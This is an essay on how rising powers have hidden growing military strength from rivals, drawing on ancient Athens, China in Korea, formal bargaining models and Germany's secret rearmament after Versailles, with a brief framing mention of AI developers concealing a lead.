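# Hiding rising strength to avoid provoking rivals: the historical record and the case of AI

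## What hiding strength means and what it would take to succeed

Hiding strength means that a growing power keeps its rivals from learning how strong it has become, so that they do not act against it while they still can. The idea is ancient, but modern discussions usually focus on Germany, which rearmed in secret after the First World War, and China, whose leaders are associated with the phrase *taoguang yanghui*, often translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". More recently, the idea has come up in relation to artificial intelligence, because a company or government with the most capable systems might want to hide how far ahead it is.

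Every case raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the power really hid its strength, and whether hiding it changed what rivals did. For example, a state can successfully hide its strength from neighbours who would have done nothing even if they had known.

### Balancing, and when it is most dangerous

States balance against a growing power when they act to offset its strength. They can build up their own forces (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing). Either can cancel the growing power's gains. If it adds ten warships and its neighbours together add fifteen, it has paid for ten ships and is less secure than before. In the extreme case, rivals start a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a state from becoming stronger later.

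A rising state is in most danger partway through its growth, when rivals can see where it is heading and can still stop it with tolerable losses. Before then it worries nobody, and afterward it may be too strong to attack. In 432 BC envoys from Corinth complained to the Spartan assembly that Sparta had failed to stop Athens during this period. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian historian Thucydides has them reproach the Spartans for waiting until an enemy has nearly doubled in size "instead of crushing it in its infancy". A rising power that expects its rivals to reason like the Corinthians has a motive to look weaker than it is.

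### Five kinds of behaviour

Concealment means keeping rivals from learning that a capability exists or how large it is. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes how China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in late 1950, while the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000. The troops and their animals hid under camouflage by day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved.

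Understatement means letting rivals see a capability while giving a false or low account of its size or purpose. Rivals could see the Soviet state in the 1920s, but Soviet intelligence misrepresented how stable it was. It ran a sham resistance group called the Trust, which told Western intelligence services that Soviet officials and army officers would overthrow the regime themselves if foreign intervention subsided. In *Disinformation* (1982), the journalist Edward Jay Epstein credits the Trust with persuading Western governments to give up plans for landings and blockades, but he doesn't document this claim, and his article is a polemic about American intelligence failures.

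Reassurance tries to change what rivals believe about intentions while leaving their beliefs about strength alone. Once Athens had fortified itself after the Persian Wars, its spokesmen stopped hiding the new wall and tried to make it look harmless. Thucydides reports that they told Sparta the wall would benefit the whole alliance.

A power exercises restraint when it has strength and does not use it, whether or not others know how strong it is. Athenian envoys claimed credit for this in 432 BC, telling the Spartans that Athens settled disputes with its subject allies under impartial laws when it could have used force. In the same speech they emphasized how powerful Athens was, so a power can exercise restraint without hiding its strength at all.

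Bluffing, the opposite of understatement, means claiming more strength than one has. In 1961, despite its boasting, the Soviet Union had deployed only four intercontinental missiles, by Epstein's count.

Concealment and restraint can be hard to tell apart from outside. A quiet state may be strong and hiding it, strong and holding back, or weak. The argument over *taoguang yanghui* is partly about whether the phrase recommends concealment or restraint.

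### Themistocles and the walls of Athens

The oldest well-described case is from Athens. Athens and Sparta had fought the Persian invasion as allies. The Persians withdrew in 479 BC, leaving only fragments of Athens' old wall standing. The Athenians then brought their families home and prepared to rebuild.

Sparta sent an embassy to dissuade the Athenians from building a wall. The Spartans would have preferred that no city have a wall, but according to Thucydides they acted mainly at the urging of their allies, who feared Athens' new navy. The envoys kept quiet about this. They asked Athens to stay unwalled and to help pull down the other walls outside the Peloponnese, the southern peninsula where Sparta lay. They argued that a future Persian invader could use a fortified city as a base.

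Themistocles, who had commanded the Athenian ships in the war, had the envoys sent home at once with a promise that Athens would send ambassadors to discuss the matter. He went to Sparta alone. His fellow ambassadors were to stay behind until the wall had reached "the height from which defence was possible". Meanwhile the whole population, including women and children, worked on the wall and tore down any building, private or public, that could supply material.

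In Sparta, Themistocles avoided the authorities. When officials asked why he did not come before the assembly, he said that he was waiting for his colleagues and could not understand what was keeping them. The Spartans liked him and believed him. Then other travellers arrived, and all reported that the wall was going up and already had some height. Themistocles replied that rumours were unreliable and that Sparta should send reputable men to look. The Spartans did, and he secretly sent word to Athens to detain the inspectors, as unobtrusively as possible, until the Athenian ambassadors were safely home. Plutarch's *Life of Themistocles*, written centuries later, adds that he wanted the inspectors as hostages for his own safety, and that one of his accusers was Polyarchus, whom the island of Aegina had sent for the purpose.

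His colleagues finally arrived with news that the wall was high enough. Themistocles then went before the Spartans and, according to Thucydides, told them openly that Athens could now protect its inhabitants and that future embassies should assume the Athenians knew their own interests.

Themistocles hid from the Spartan government only that work on the wall had begun and how far it had got. Sparta had already guessed that Athens meant to build, which is why it sent an embassy, and the navy that frightened Sparta's allies was in plain view. The secret leaked before the wall was ready. From then on, he delayed Sparta's response by discrediting accurate reports and then by having Athens detain the people sent to check them.

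We don't know how long the deception lasted. Thucydides says only that the Athenians walled their city "in a little while". He describes foundations of unworked stones laid in whatever order people brought them, with columns from tombs and pieces of sculpture among them. In *The Ancient Circuit Wall of Athens* (2011), the archaeologist Anna Maria Theocharaki dates the wall to 479/8 BC and notes that its builders reused much material from older buildings. This supports Thucydides' account of hurried construction, but it can't confirm the deception.

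Themistocles needed secrecy only until the wall was high enough to defend, and he planned to tell Sparta then. The deception could not have lasted long anyway, because Sparta would eventually have missed its detained inspectors and the Athenian ambassadors had to get home. More important, Athens wanted the wall to give it influence as well as safety. Themistocles told the Spartans that no city could have an equal voice in the alliance's councils without matching military strength, and strength that Sparta did not know about could not have given Athens that voice.

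### Four conditions

Hiding rising strength works only if four conditions hold. Rivals must fail to notice the growth, or discount it. They must also be rivals who would have acted if they had known. Secrecy must help the rising power more than it harms it. Finally, the concealment must last until the rising power is safe.

A rival may fail to see growing strength, or may see signs of it and discount them. The Spartans heard about the wall and for a while explained it away. In 1950 the American government knew that some Chinese troops were in Korea, but it took the lack of visible preparation as evidence that China did not mean to fight in earnest. Slantchev mentions that Beijing had not been readied for air raids and that there had been no economic mobilisation. Strength is often hardest to hide when there is enough of it to make hiding worthwhile. In a secret assessment from the 1960s,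 reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* volume, American intelligence concluded that the Soviets could hide more than they were then hiding, but probably not enough strategic weapons to alter the balance significantly.

A rising power gains little by hiding its strength unless its rivals would have acted on what they saw. This is the condition that people most often take for granted. The Corinthians, however, told the Spartans that Athens might draw some confidence from Sparta's failure to notice things, but would draw far more from knowing that "you see, but do not care to interfere". An analyst writing around 1970 for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had a similar worry about Washington. If the United States caught the Soviets violating an arms treaty, it could in principle cancel the treaty, but the analyst thought this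 "an almost empty threat", because governments that have spent years securing an agreement do not want to lose it. In the case of the Middle East ceasefire of August 1970, the United States had hard evidence of violations and decided not to upset the peace negotiations. *The politics of verification* (1985), from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that studies arms control, describes a wide gap between the technical means of monitoring and the political will that goes with them.

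Hiding strength also prevents it from deterring rivals or winning concessions from them. China's hidden army achieved surprise in 1950, but a visible one might have persuaded the Americans to halt well short of the Chinese border, which is what China wanted. However, a visible army would have been exposed to American air power. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes this as a standing trade-off in peacetime competition between showing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it to preserve its value in war.

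Some of the drawbacks of secrecy are more mundane. When Soviet planners chose a site for their first plutonium plant, they dropped a remote location near the Ufa River in favour of one beside a lake. Dagger and Cloak's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007) quotes a letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had explained why. Cooling towers would give off large clouds of steam, especially in winter, and reveal the plant, whereas lake water would make the towers unnecessary. Secrecy can occasionally help the work itself. Joseph and Poznansky's *Secret Innovation* (2024) uses a formal model of government research to argue that secrecy can help risky, ambitious projects survive their early phase.

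The last condition, that the hiding must last long enough, can be written as an inequality:

**D + R ≥ T**

Here D is the detection delay, the time from the start of the build-up until rivals know enough to act on it. R is the response delay, the time they then need to act effectively. T is the time from the start of the build-up until the power is safe, meaning that stopping it would take greater sacrifices than rivals are willing to make. The notation separates these three durations but can't be used to predict outcomes, since nobody knows all three in advance.

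Suppose a wall takes six months to become defensible and a hostile neighbour needs two months to assemble an army. If the neighbour learns of the work on the first day, its army arrives four months before the wall is defensible, so the builders have to hide the work for at least four months. If the neighbour needs seven months to assemble its army, the builders can work in the open. Compared with a build-up that rivals notice at once, hiding therefore changes the outcome only when R is shorter than T and D + R is at least as long as T.

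In the Athenian case, it is debatable when the Spartans "knew enough to act". It could have been when the travellers' reports came in, or only when Themistocles confessed. The choice doesn't change the sum of D and R, because it only determines whether the weeks or days spent on the inspection count towards R (using the earlier date) or D (using the later one).

The three quantities also affect one another. Hiding may force a builder to work slowly or in scattered places, which lengthens T. Rivals who discover they were deceived may move faster than rivals who watched the build-up from the beginning, which shortens R. Together, these changes can cancel most of the advantage of an extra year of D.

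### Why success is hard to prove

Whether hiding worked depends on what rivals would have done had they known, which nobody observed. This makes even the Athenian wall hard to judge, despite the detailed narrative. There is some reason to think that Sparta would have intervened, since its allies were frightened and Themistocles feared that the Spartans would not let the Athenian ambassadors go once they heard the facts. But Thucydides also writes that the Spartan embassy had come to give advice, not to stop the work, and that Spartan feeling towards Athens was very friendly at the time. (In Charles Forster Smith's translation, the Spartans offered their suggestion in the common interest "as they professed", which leaves room for doubt about their motives.) Plutarch also records the historian Theopompus's claim that Themistocles had bribed the ephors, Sparta's chief magistrates, although most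 writers held that he had fooled them.

Deception, goodwill and bribery would all have produced the same visible result, in which Athens got its wall and Sparta did nothing. Sparta's continued inaction after the announcement does not help tell them apart, because by then the wall was defensible. Themistocles very probably gained time, but Thucydides, writing decades later, does not settle whether Athens needed it. Better evidence would have to come from the rivals' side, showing what their leaders knew, which responses they considered and rejected, and whether they behaved differently once they found out. No such records survive for ancient Sparta, but many do for the governments that watched Germany between the wars.

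A second defect of the historical record is that it contains only the secrets that came out, so past success at uncovering secrets is little guide to how many remain hidden. According to the CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers*, the identity of a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, stayed hidden in FBI files for seven decades. The FBI had known since 1955 that the man, Oscar Seborer, had defected to the Soviet bloc, so historians can remain unaware of the truth long after a government has learned it. A Soviet diplomat gave the NRO analyst another example over dinner. In 1961 the Soviets had found a German wartime cache at Kursk, apparently thousands of tons of bombs and shells, which had lain undiscovered on their own territory for at least 17 years. The same analyst argued that American intelligence owed much of its success to a peculiar form of Soviet cooperation,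 and had grown complacent because it did not recognise this.

This problem is milder for hiding strength than for espionage. A power that hides its strength until it is safe will usually then want to use that strength or have it acknowledged, as Athens did, which ends the secrecy. The cases most likely to be missing from the record are build-ups that a government hid and later abandoned, and those that a rival discovered and chose not to mention. Exposed failures are well documented. Dividing the known successes by the known attempts would therefore not give the strategy's actual success rate.

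## What formal models say about when hiding pays

Some researchers have turned to formal models because the historical record is a poor guide to how often hiding works. A formal model of this kind is a simplified game that specifies the players, their possible moves, what each can observe and how much each values every outcome. The researcher then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu built such a model for the Washington think tank CSIS in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, which the website The Republic of Agora (2024) reprints. The paper gives a related reason for using a model: most states conceal or exaggerate their military power.

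### Secret arming and preventive war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) models a state that could arm, called the target, and a rival that could attack it first, called the deterrer. The target decides whether to pay for new weapons, which arrive only after a delay. During the delay, the deterrer may find evidence of the programme. It then either attacks or offers the target a share of whatever the two are disputing. An attack brings losses but stops the weapons from arriving. If the deterrer does not attack and the target did invest, the target becomes stronger and can insist on a larger share from then on.

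In the model, a shift in power is something a government chooses, whereas earlier work often treated it as something that happens to states, for example through economic growth.

If the deterrer could see every investment, there would never be a war. When the new weapons would harm the deterrer more than a war would, the target knows that investing will bring an attack, so it doesn't invest. When they would do less harm than a war, the target arms and the deterrer puts up with it.

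Secrecy removes this stability. If targets never armed, a deterrer without evidence would have no reason to attack, and a target that expected to be left alone could gain by arming secretly. But if targets always armed, deterrers would always attack, and arming would be a waste of money. In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The target sometimes arms, and the deterrer sometimes attacks without evidence, so some attacks hit targets that had not armed.

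The model's conditions use the following quantities, with the disputed prize worth 1 in each period:

- wT(0) and wT(1) are what the target can expect from a war without and with the new weapons.
- wD(0) is what the deterrer can expect from a war before the weapons arrive.
- k is the cost of the investment to the target.
- δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with the present one.
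- ps is the chance that the deterrer detects an investment. There are no false alarms, so evidence of a programme always means that there is one.

Two abbreviations make the conditions easier to read. Let G = δ[wT(1) − wT(0)], the value of the weapons to the target, which is also the harm they do to the deterrer. Let C = 1 − wT(0) − wD(0), the value that a war destroys. Peace is certain if any of these three conditions holds:

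**G ≤ k** (the weapons aren't worth their price, so the target doesn't arm)

**G ≤ C** (the weapons aren't worth a war, so the deterrer tolerates them)

**(1 − ps)G ≤ k** (detection is so likely that secret arming isn't worth attempting)

When detection is certain, ps equals 1 and the left side of the last condition is zero, so the condition always holds. This formalizes the claim that fully visible arming never leads to war.

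If all three conditions fail, the target arms with probability q, and a deterrer that has found no evidence holds back with probability r:

**q = 1 / [ps + (1 − ps)G/C]**

**r = k / [(1 − ps)G]**

In a simplified example with invented numbers, wT(0) = 0.30, wT(1) = 0.70, wD(0) = 0.60, k = 0.12 and δ = 1. The weapons are then worth 0.40 to the target, and a war destroys 0.10. If the deterrer has an even chance of detecting an investment, q is 0.40 and r is 0.60.

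In 100 such pairs of states, 40 targets arm. The deterrers catch 20 of them and attack all 20. They have no evidence against the other 80 targets, of which 20 are secretly arming and 60 are not. They attack 40 percent of these 80 as well, hitting 8 that are arming and 24 that are not. Of the 52 wars in total, 24 are against states that were not arming.

Of the 40 targets that arm, only 12 get their weapons. Each therefore has a 30 percent chance of gaining 0.40, which is worth 0.12 on average, exactly the cost of the investment. Whenever the model predicts some risk of war, the deterrer attacks just often enough to cancel the average gain from secret arming, so the target ends up no better off than if the weapons had never been available. Hiding can therefore benefit the target on average only if the deterrer underestimates how tempting it is to hide, or for some other reason attacks less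 often than the model predicts.

The next table keeps all the other numbers fixed and changes only the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Targets that arm | Pairs that go to war | Share of wars against unarmed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| 70% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove the general result that better detection reduces both the number of wars and the share that are mistaken. But targets also arm more often as detection improves, until they suddenly stop. When detection is good, a lack of evidence is more reassuring, so deterrers attack less often on suspicion alone, which makes secret arming safer for targets that escape detection.

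In terms of the inequality D + R ≥ T, ps is the chance that the detection delay ends while an attack can still stop the weapons. In the model, a deterrer with evidence can attack at once. This leaves out the response delay, which in practice may be longer than the detection delay.

Debs and Monteiro also analyse a version that continues indefinitely, in which a preventive war stops the target from arming for a fixed number of periods. If an attack would set the programme back only briefly, the deterrer may prefer to let the target arm. The two sides could also make a deal in which the deterrer pays the target not to arm. The payments have to be large enough to outweigh the temptation to arm secretly. But the larger they are, the more attractive war becomes to the deterrer, because a war would stop the arming without any payments. The deal can therefore fail even if both sides care a lot about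 the future.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying it had to remove weapons of mass destruction, but found no active programmes. Debs and Monteiro present this as an example of a mistaken preventive war. On their reading, the American government could not tell whether Iraq had a programme that might suddenly produce weapons, and Iraq could not prove that it had none. Iraq had also run a secret nuclear programme before 1991, so the lack of evidence was not very reassuring.

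The political scientist David Lake, whose account of the war the article had challenged, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He agreed with much of the argument but thought it missed important parts of what happened. For one thing, Saddam Hussein was deliberately unclear about his intentions and programmes through the 1990s and up to the return of UN inspectors in late 2002, rather than trying to prove that he was disarmed. Lake thinks he wanted to keep Iran and Iraq's own Shia majority in doubt about what weapons he had. That would make his behaviour closer to bluffing than to concealment, since he gained from being thought stronger than he was. Lake concedes that the model can produce a mistaken war without this second audience, but he considers the audience central to why bargaining failed in this case.

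Lake also writes that everyone in the Bush administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing these weapons. This objection is harder to reconcile with the model. In the model, a deterrer that attacks without evidence knows it may be wrong but considers waiting too dangerous. A government that feels sure of a programme that doesn't exist has treated a false alarm as proof, and the model rules out false alarms. One reader replied to Lake that calling the decision rational given that belief ignores how irrationally the administration formed the belief.

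His last objection concerns the cost of the war. Debs and Monteiro show that a preventive war makes sense only if its cost is low enough and it removes the threat. The administration counted the war as a success if it removed Saddam, and did not consider what governing Iraq afterward would cost. A deterrer that underestimates the cost of war, C, will attack in cases where the model predicts peace.

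Lake's objections imply that hiding strength is more dangerous for a state than the model suggests. In the model, the deterrer attacks an unarmed target only as often as its own interests justify, but a real deterrer may attack because it has misread the evidence or misjudged the toll of a war. The target can do little to prevent either mistake.

### Strong players that make modest demands

The target in Debs and Monteiro's model hides its effort to get a weapon it does not yet have, while Slantchev considers a player that is already strong and is bargaining with a rival that doesn't know this.

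During bargaining, the strong player wants its rival to think it strong, because rivals concede more to a strong opponent. But if bargaining fails, it would rather have been thought weak, because a rival that underestimates it will fight unprepared. Most earlier models left out this benefit of seeming weak because they fixed each side's chance of winning regardless of what the other side believed.

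In Slantchev's game, player 1 demands a share of a prize worth 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects the demand. Rejection means war, but player 2 can first pay to arm itself further. Arming is worth the money against a strong opponent and not against a weak one. Player 2 therefore arms when its belief that player 1 is strong rises above a threshold:

**q = [k − (wn − wa)] / [(sn − sa) − (wn − wa)]**

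Here q stands for a belief, no longer for the chance of arming, and k is player 2's cost of arming. A weak player 1 wins the war with probability wn if player 2 has not armed and wa if it has. For a strong player 1, these probabilities are sn and sa.

Suppose that if player 2 arms, a weak opponent's chance of winning falls from wn = 0.30 to wa = 0.25, and a strong opponent's falls from sn = 0.70 to sa = 0.50. Arming also takes k = 0.10 off player 2's payoff. On balance, player 2 loses 0.05 by arming against a weak opponent and gains 0.10 by arming against a strong one. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 0.05/0.15, so player 2 arms if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is more than one in three.

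A high demand reveals that player 1 is strong, since only a strong player would risk making it. In what Slantchev calls a feint equilibrium, the strong player sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak player would make. It does so with probability (1 − p)q / [p(1 − q)], where p is player 2's belief, before any demand, that player 1 is strong. In the example, the strong player feigns weakness half the time if p is one half and a quarter of the time if p is two thirds.

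Suppose that each side also loses 0.05 if there is a war. The modest demand is then for about 0.48 of the prize and the high demand for 0.65. Player 2 always accepts the modest demand, but it rejects the high one five times out of six, and then arms and fights. On average a strong player gets about 0.48 from either demand, so in this example feigning weakness is exactly as good as showing strength. A weak player could get only 0.35 without a fight if player 2 knew it was weak, but it gets about 0.48 because strong players sometimes make the same modest demand.

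The strong player's motives change if war would bring only small losses. In the example, when the two sides' losses from fighting total less than about 0.07, the strong player would rather fight even an armed opponent than settle for the modest terms. It still makes the modest demand sometimes, but only because player 2 may reject it and go to war unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

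In the model, strong players feign weakness less often when surprise is worth more, contrary to what one would expect. Suppose the strong player's chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.70 to 0.80. An unprepared war is now more dangerous for player 2, so it arms on less suspicion, and the threshold falls from one third to one fifth. With p still at one half, the strong player now feigns weakness a quarter of the time instead of half. Raising the cost of arming has the opposite effect. If k rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the strong player feigns weakness about 88 percent of the time. The model thus predicts the most deception against rivals that find it costly to prepare.

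The same reasoning may explain why states sometimes keep defensive alliances secret, even though an alliance that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. If a state announces an ally, its enemy may build up its forces or find an ally of its own. A state that expects this might prefer to give up deterrence and fight with unexpected help if war comes. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in crises, because open political debate makes it hard for their leaders to pretend to be less resolved than they are.

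### China's entry into the Korean War

Slantchev developed the model partly to explain why China kept its army in Korea secret. By late September 1950, American and other UN forces had broken the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify the country. China wanted to prevent this, but it prepared a surprise attack instead of deploying openly. The attack had, as the economist Thomas Schelling put it, "no prospect of deterrence".

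Besides hiding its troops, China asked for less than it wanted. At one point it indicated that South Korean troops could cross the parallel as long as American troops did not. It sent its warnings through a diplomatic channel that the Americans were known to distrust, and never made a direct statement to the United Nations. Washington concluded that the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, but the hidden Chinese armies defeated it.

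In the model's terms, China made the demand a weak player would make. It gave up the better terms it might have won by showing its troops, so that they could stay hidden from American aircraft until they attacked. China knew how dangerous the aircraft were and had tried hard to get Soviet air cover. MacArthur had told President Truman that there would be "the greatest slaughter" if the Chinese intervened.

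The fit is suggestive, but Slantchev does not claim it settles the history. His sketch leaves out domestic politics on both sides, and he notes that Mao hesitated for a long time. War may have been unavoidable by November, because perhaps only open Soviet support for China would have stopped the Americans. Other historians reject the premise that China wanted to avoid war, and some think its threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them.

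China clearly hid its strength, and this changed how its enemy fought. It also encouraged the American advance that China had wanted to prevent, though whether an open deployment would have prevented the fighting remains uncertain. An important difference from the case of a rising power is that China hid an existing army for a matter of weeks in order to fight better, rather than waiting to become too strong to stop.

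Feigning weakness can also mislead the side that does it. When a rival starts taking large risks, that is normally a sign of strength. But a power that has fooled its rival into overconfidence will attribute the risk-taking to its own deception, and may ignore a real warning.

### When to reveal a secret capability

Green and Long ask, without using equations, when showing a secret capability is better than saving it for war. Long explains their argument in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast episode that distinguishes clandestine capabilities from ordinary military secrets. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a method of breaking into the enemy's computers may stop working altogether, because the enemy can fix the weakness it depends on.

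*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) introduces the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but does not tell the Americans in time. Unlike that device, a real clandestine capability often works less well once others know about it, and merely claiming to have one invites disbelief.

They propose that a state can more safely reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same thing and the opponent would be slow to develop a countermeasure. It should conceal a capability that is unique and easy to counter. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses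 it relied on fairly easily, and Washington did not tell them about it.

In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio conversations after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. This revealed that the Americans could listen to Soviet air defence, but the administration had other sources of intelligence. Changing codes and procedures would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul. Publishing the conversations allowed the administration to show that the Soviet government had lied about the incident.

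The American ability to track Soviet missile submarines moved from one category to the other. In the 1960s it gave the United States a unique source of warning about a Soviet attack, and American officials guarded it closely because they thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed it to the Soviets, who developed longer-range missiles and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find the submarines and had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet ones even if they understood the problem. Admirals now discussed submarine tracking much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim had been to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great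 to overcome.

Long argues that revealing such capabilities is most useful in peacetime. In a major war, a state will just use them. In a crisis, revealing one may make the opponent back down, but unless the state secures a lasting political gain, the opponent can fix its weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Jensen and colleagues see more use for revelation during crises. They argue that it can make sense as a substitute for military action, as a way to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or as compensation for weakness on the battlefield.

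A state can sometimes avoid choosing between revealing a capability and hiding it by showing what it does but not how it works. Green and Long describe an apparent American effort to do this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, in which the Pentagon let the Soviets learn that the technology was effective while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. This account relies partly on the recollections of a CIA officer who helped design the deception, and Green and Long say only that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

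Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, similarly argues that a navy can demonstrate that its missiles can hit ships from hundreds of miles away without disclosing how their guidance works. Holmes adds that crews can't practise realistically with a secret weapon, so it may fail when they need it. Green and Long find a related problem among planners. Very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret programmes, so even in classified war games many participants have to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work.

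Appearances can also mislead without any secrecy. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck, while American ships stored better missiles inside their hulls. The Soviet ships looked more impressive but were less capable, and the American navy ended up understating its strength when it would have preferred to show it.

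*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog's exchange of letters with Green and Long, discusses the further danger that secret technology will spread. An opponent may need years to develop countermeasures but still learn enough from a disclosure to start building the same capability. A state that considered only the two tests could therefore reveal something it would have done better to hide.

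Green and Long's Cold War examples come from the United States, which was already a superpower. When it revealed its strength in the 1980s, it hoped to persuade the Soviets that competing was hopeless. A rising power that does the same may instead persuade its rivals to act while they still can. Revealing strength could have either effect, depending on whether rivals think they still have time to stop the country that reveals it.

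### Containment and honest signals

So far the rival has been trying to find out how strong the other side is, but it may care just as much about what the other side wants. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, describes the conventional view that rivals can learn little from a rising state's friendly behaviour, because even a hostile state has every reason to avoid opposition by acting friendly while it is weak.

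In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) uses a formal model to argue that a declining state can learn more about a rising state's intentions through limited containment, meaning some resistance but not war. A hostile rising state that faces some resistance whatever it does has less to gain by waiting and pretending to be friendly, so it is more likely to reveal itself early. Cooperation then becomes better evidence that a rising state is friendly. In the model, this evidence is enough to keep the declining state from starting a preventive war even when power is shifting quickly, and such a war occurs only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals conflict.

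In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder extend the idea to low-level conflict. They argue that when states can do each other moderate harm, a rising state can give more credible assurances, and the two sides may avoid a larger conflict.

These results concern reassurance rather than concealment, but they complicate the case for keeping a low profile. If a rising state behaves well to avoid all opposition, its good behaviour may convince nobody. Rivals have more reason to believe it if it behaves well despite some opposition. They still have to limit their containment, which may be difficult if they suspect that the state is hiding weapons.

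### What the models leave out

All these arguments treat each government as a single actor with consistent goals, and the formal models also assume that it draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Some of the cases don't fit these assumptions. The Bush administration was certain of something false, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to obstruct changes that would have helped their country. If only a few people in a government know about a secret programme, the government may be unable to weigh the benefits of revealing it.

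The results can also depend on technical choices. In Slantchev's basic model, a strong player may feign weakness by making a modest demand that carries a real risk of war. This feint disappears in a second version, where both sides choose how hard to fight. Slantchev suspects this is a side effect of the formula he used to relate effort to victory. The basic model also has several equilibria, including one in which strong players always reveal their strength and one in which weak players bluff, so he has to argue separately that the feint is the most plausible.

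None of the models estimates how often hiding succeeds. The percentages in the examples above follow from made-up payoffs, and small changes can have large effects. Raising the chance of detection from 60 to 70 percent, for example, eliminated war. To apply the models to a real case, one would need to know how likely the rival was to discover the build-up, how much it expected a war to harm it, and how much it feared the new weapons. For most secret build-ups, nobody recorded these judgements at the time, and where someone did, the records usually come from the deceived governments.

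## How Germany hid its rearmament, 1919–1935

Germany's rearmament between the world wars is unusually well documented, because the Allies captured many of the German government's files at the end of the Second World War. The files have gaps, and Chambon (2026), in *Bombers and Bread*, an economic study of Nazi military spending, notes that the regime probably destroyed much of the evidence about arms production deliberately. Still, enough survives to show how German officers and officials hid aircraft, soldiers and money from the Allies, and sometimes from their own parliament.

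### What the Treaty of Versailles allowed

The victors of the First World War set limits on Germany's military in the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919. Under the terms reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), Germany could keep an army of 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It had to end conscription and dissolve the General Staff, which had planned its wars. It could not make or import tanks, armoured cars or poison gas. The navy could have six battleships and 15,000 men but no submarines, according to History Hit's *The 10 Key Terms of the Treaty of Versailles*. Germany could not have an air force.

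Some of the Versailles Treaty's less famous clauses covered trained military personnel. Ordinary soldiers had to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, and the army could release no more than 5 percent of its men per year before their terms ended. Without these rules, Germany could have trained 100,000 recruits, sent them home as a reserve and started again with the next 100,000. Article 179 barred Germany from sending military missions abroad and required it to stop its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces.

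### Hiding equipment

Anthony Fokker, a Dutch aircraft manufacturer, carried out the first large evasion. He had built the D.VII, a fighter the Allies feared so much that they singled it out by name for surrender. He hid aircraft in barns across Germany, then loaded them onto trains under tarpaulins, with rigging that disguised their outlines, and staged diversions as the trains crossed into the Netherlands. He saved 120 aircraft, 400 engines and material worth an estimated 8 million dollars in all. He also left a few airframes behind for the Allied inspectors, who might have been suspicious if they had found none.

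Fokker mainly wanted to stay in business, but the German military benefited too. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. According to the history site HistoryNet, the German army responded by secretly ordering 50 of Fokker's new D XIII fighters, which were among the fastest aircraft of the time. When the crisis passed, the army shipped them to Russia.

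Hidden weapons become less useful as they age. A fighter plane from 1918 would have been little use in 1930, so the German army needed pilots and somewhere to develop new aircraft.

### Bases and design offices abroad

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, sought military cooperation with Soviet Russia, which disliked the postwar order as much as Germany did. The contacts began badly, according to the historian Ian Johnson's *Sowing the Wind* in War on the Rocks. In 1919 Seeckt sent Enver Pasha, a former Turkish war minister, to Russia by plane with sensitive German military papers. The plane crash-landed in Lithuania, whose government detained him, and a junior German officer broke him out of jail before the Allies could get hold of him and the papers. Enver reached Moscow the following year. Germany and the Soviet state established normal relations in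 the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922, and their armies agreed on secret military cooperation soon afterward.

At first Seeckt wanted German companies to make banned weapons in Soviet factories, but most of these ventures failed because the Soviet government was too poor to order enough. The largest was a Junkers aircraft factory at Fili, outside Moscow, which built only about 150 planes in two years. In December 1926, after heavy losses, the owner of Junkers leaked details of the programme to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* then ran the story under a headline about munitions shipments from Russia, and the German government lost a vote of no confidence.

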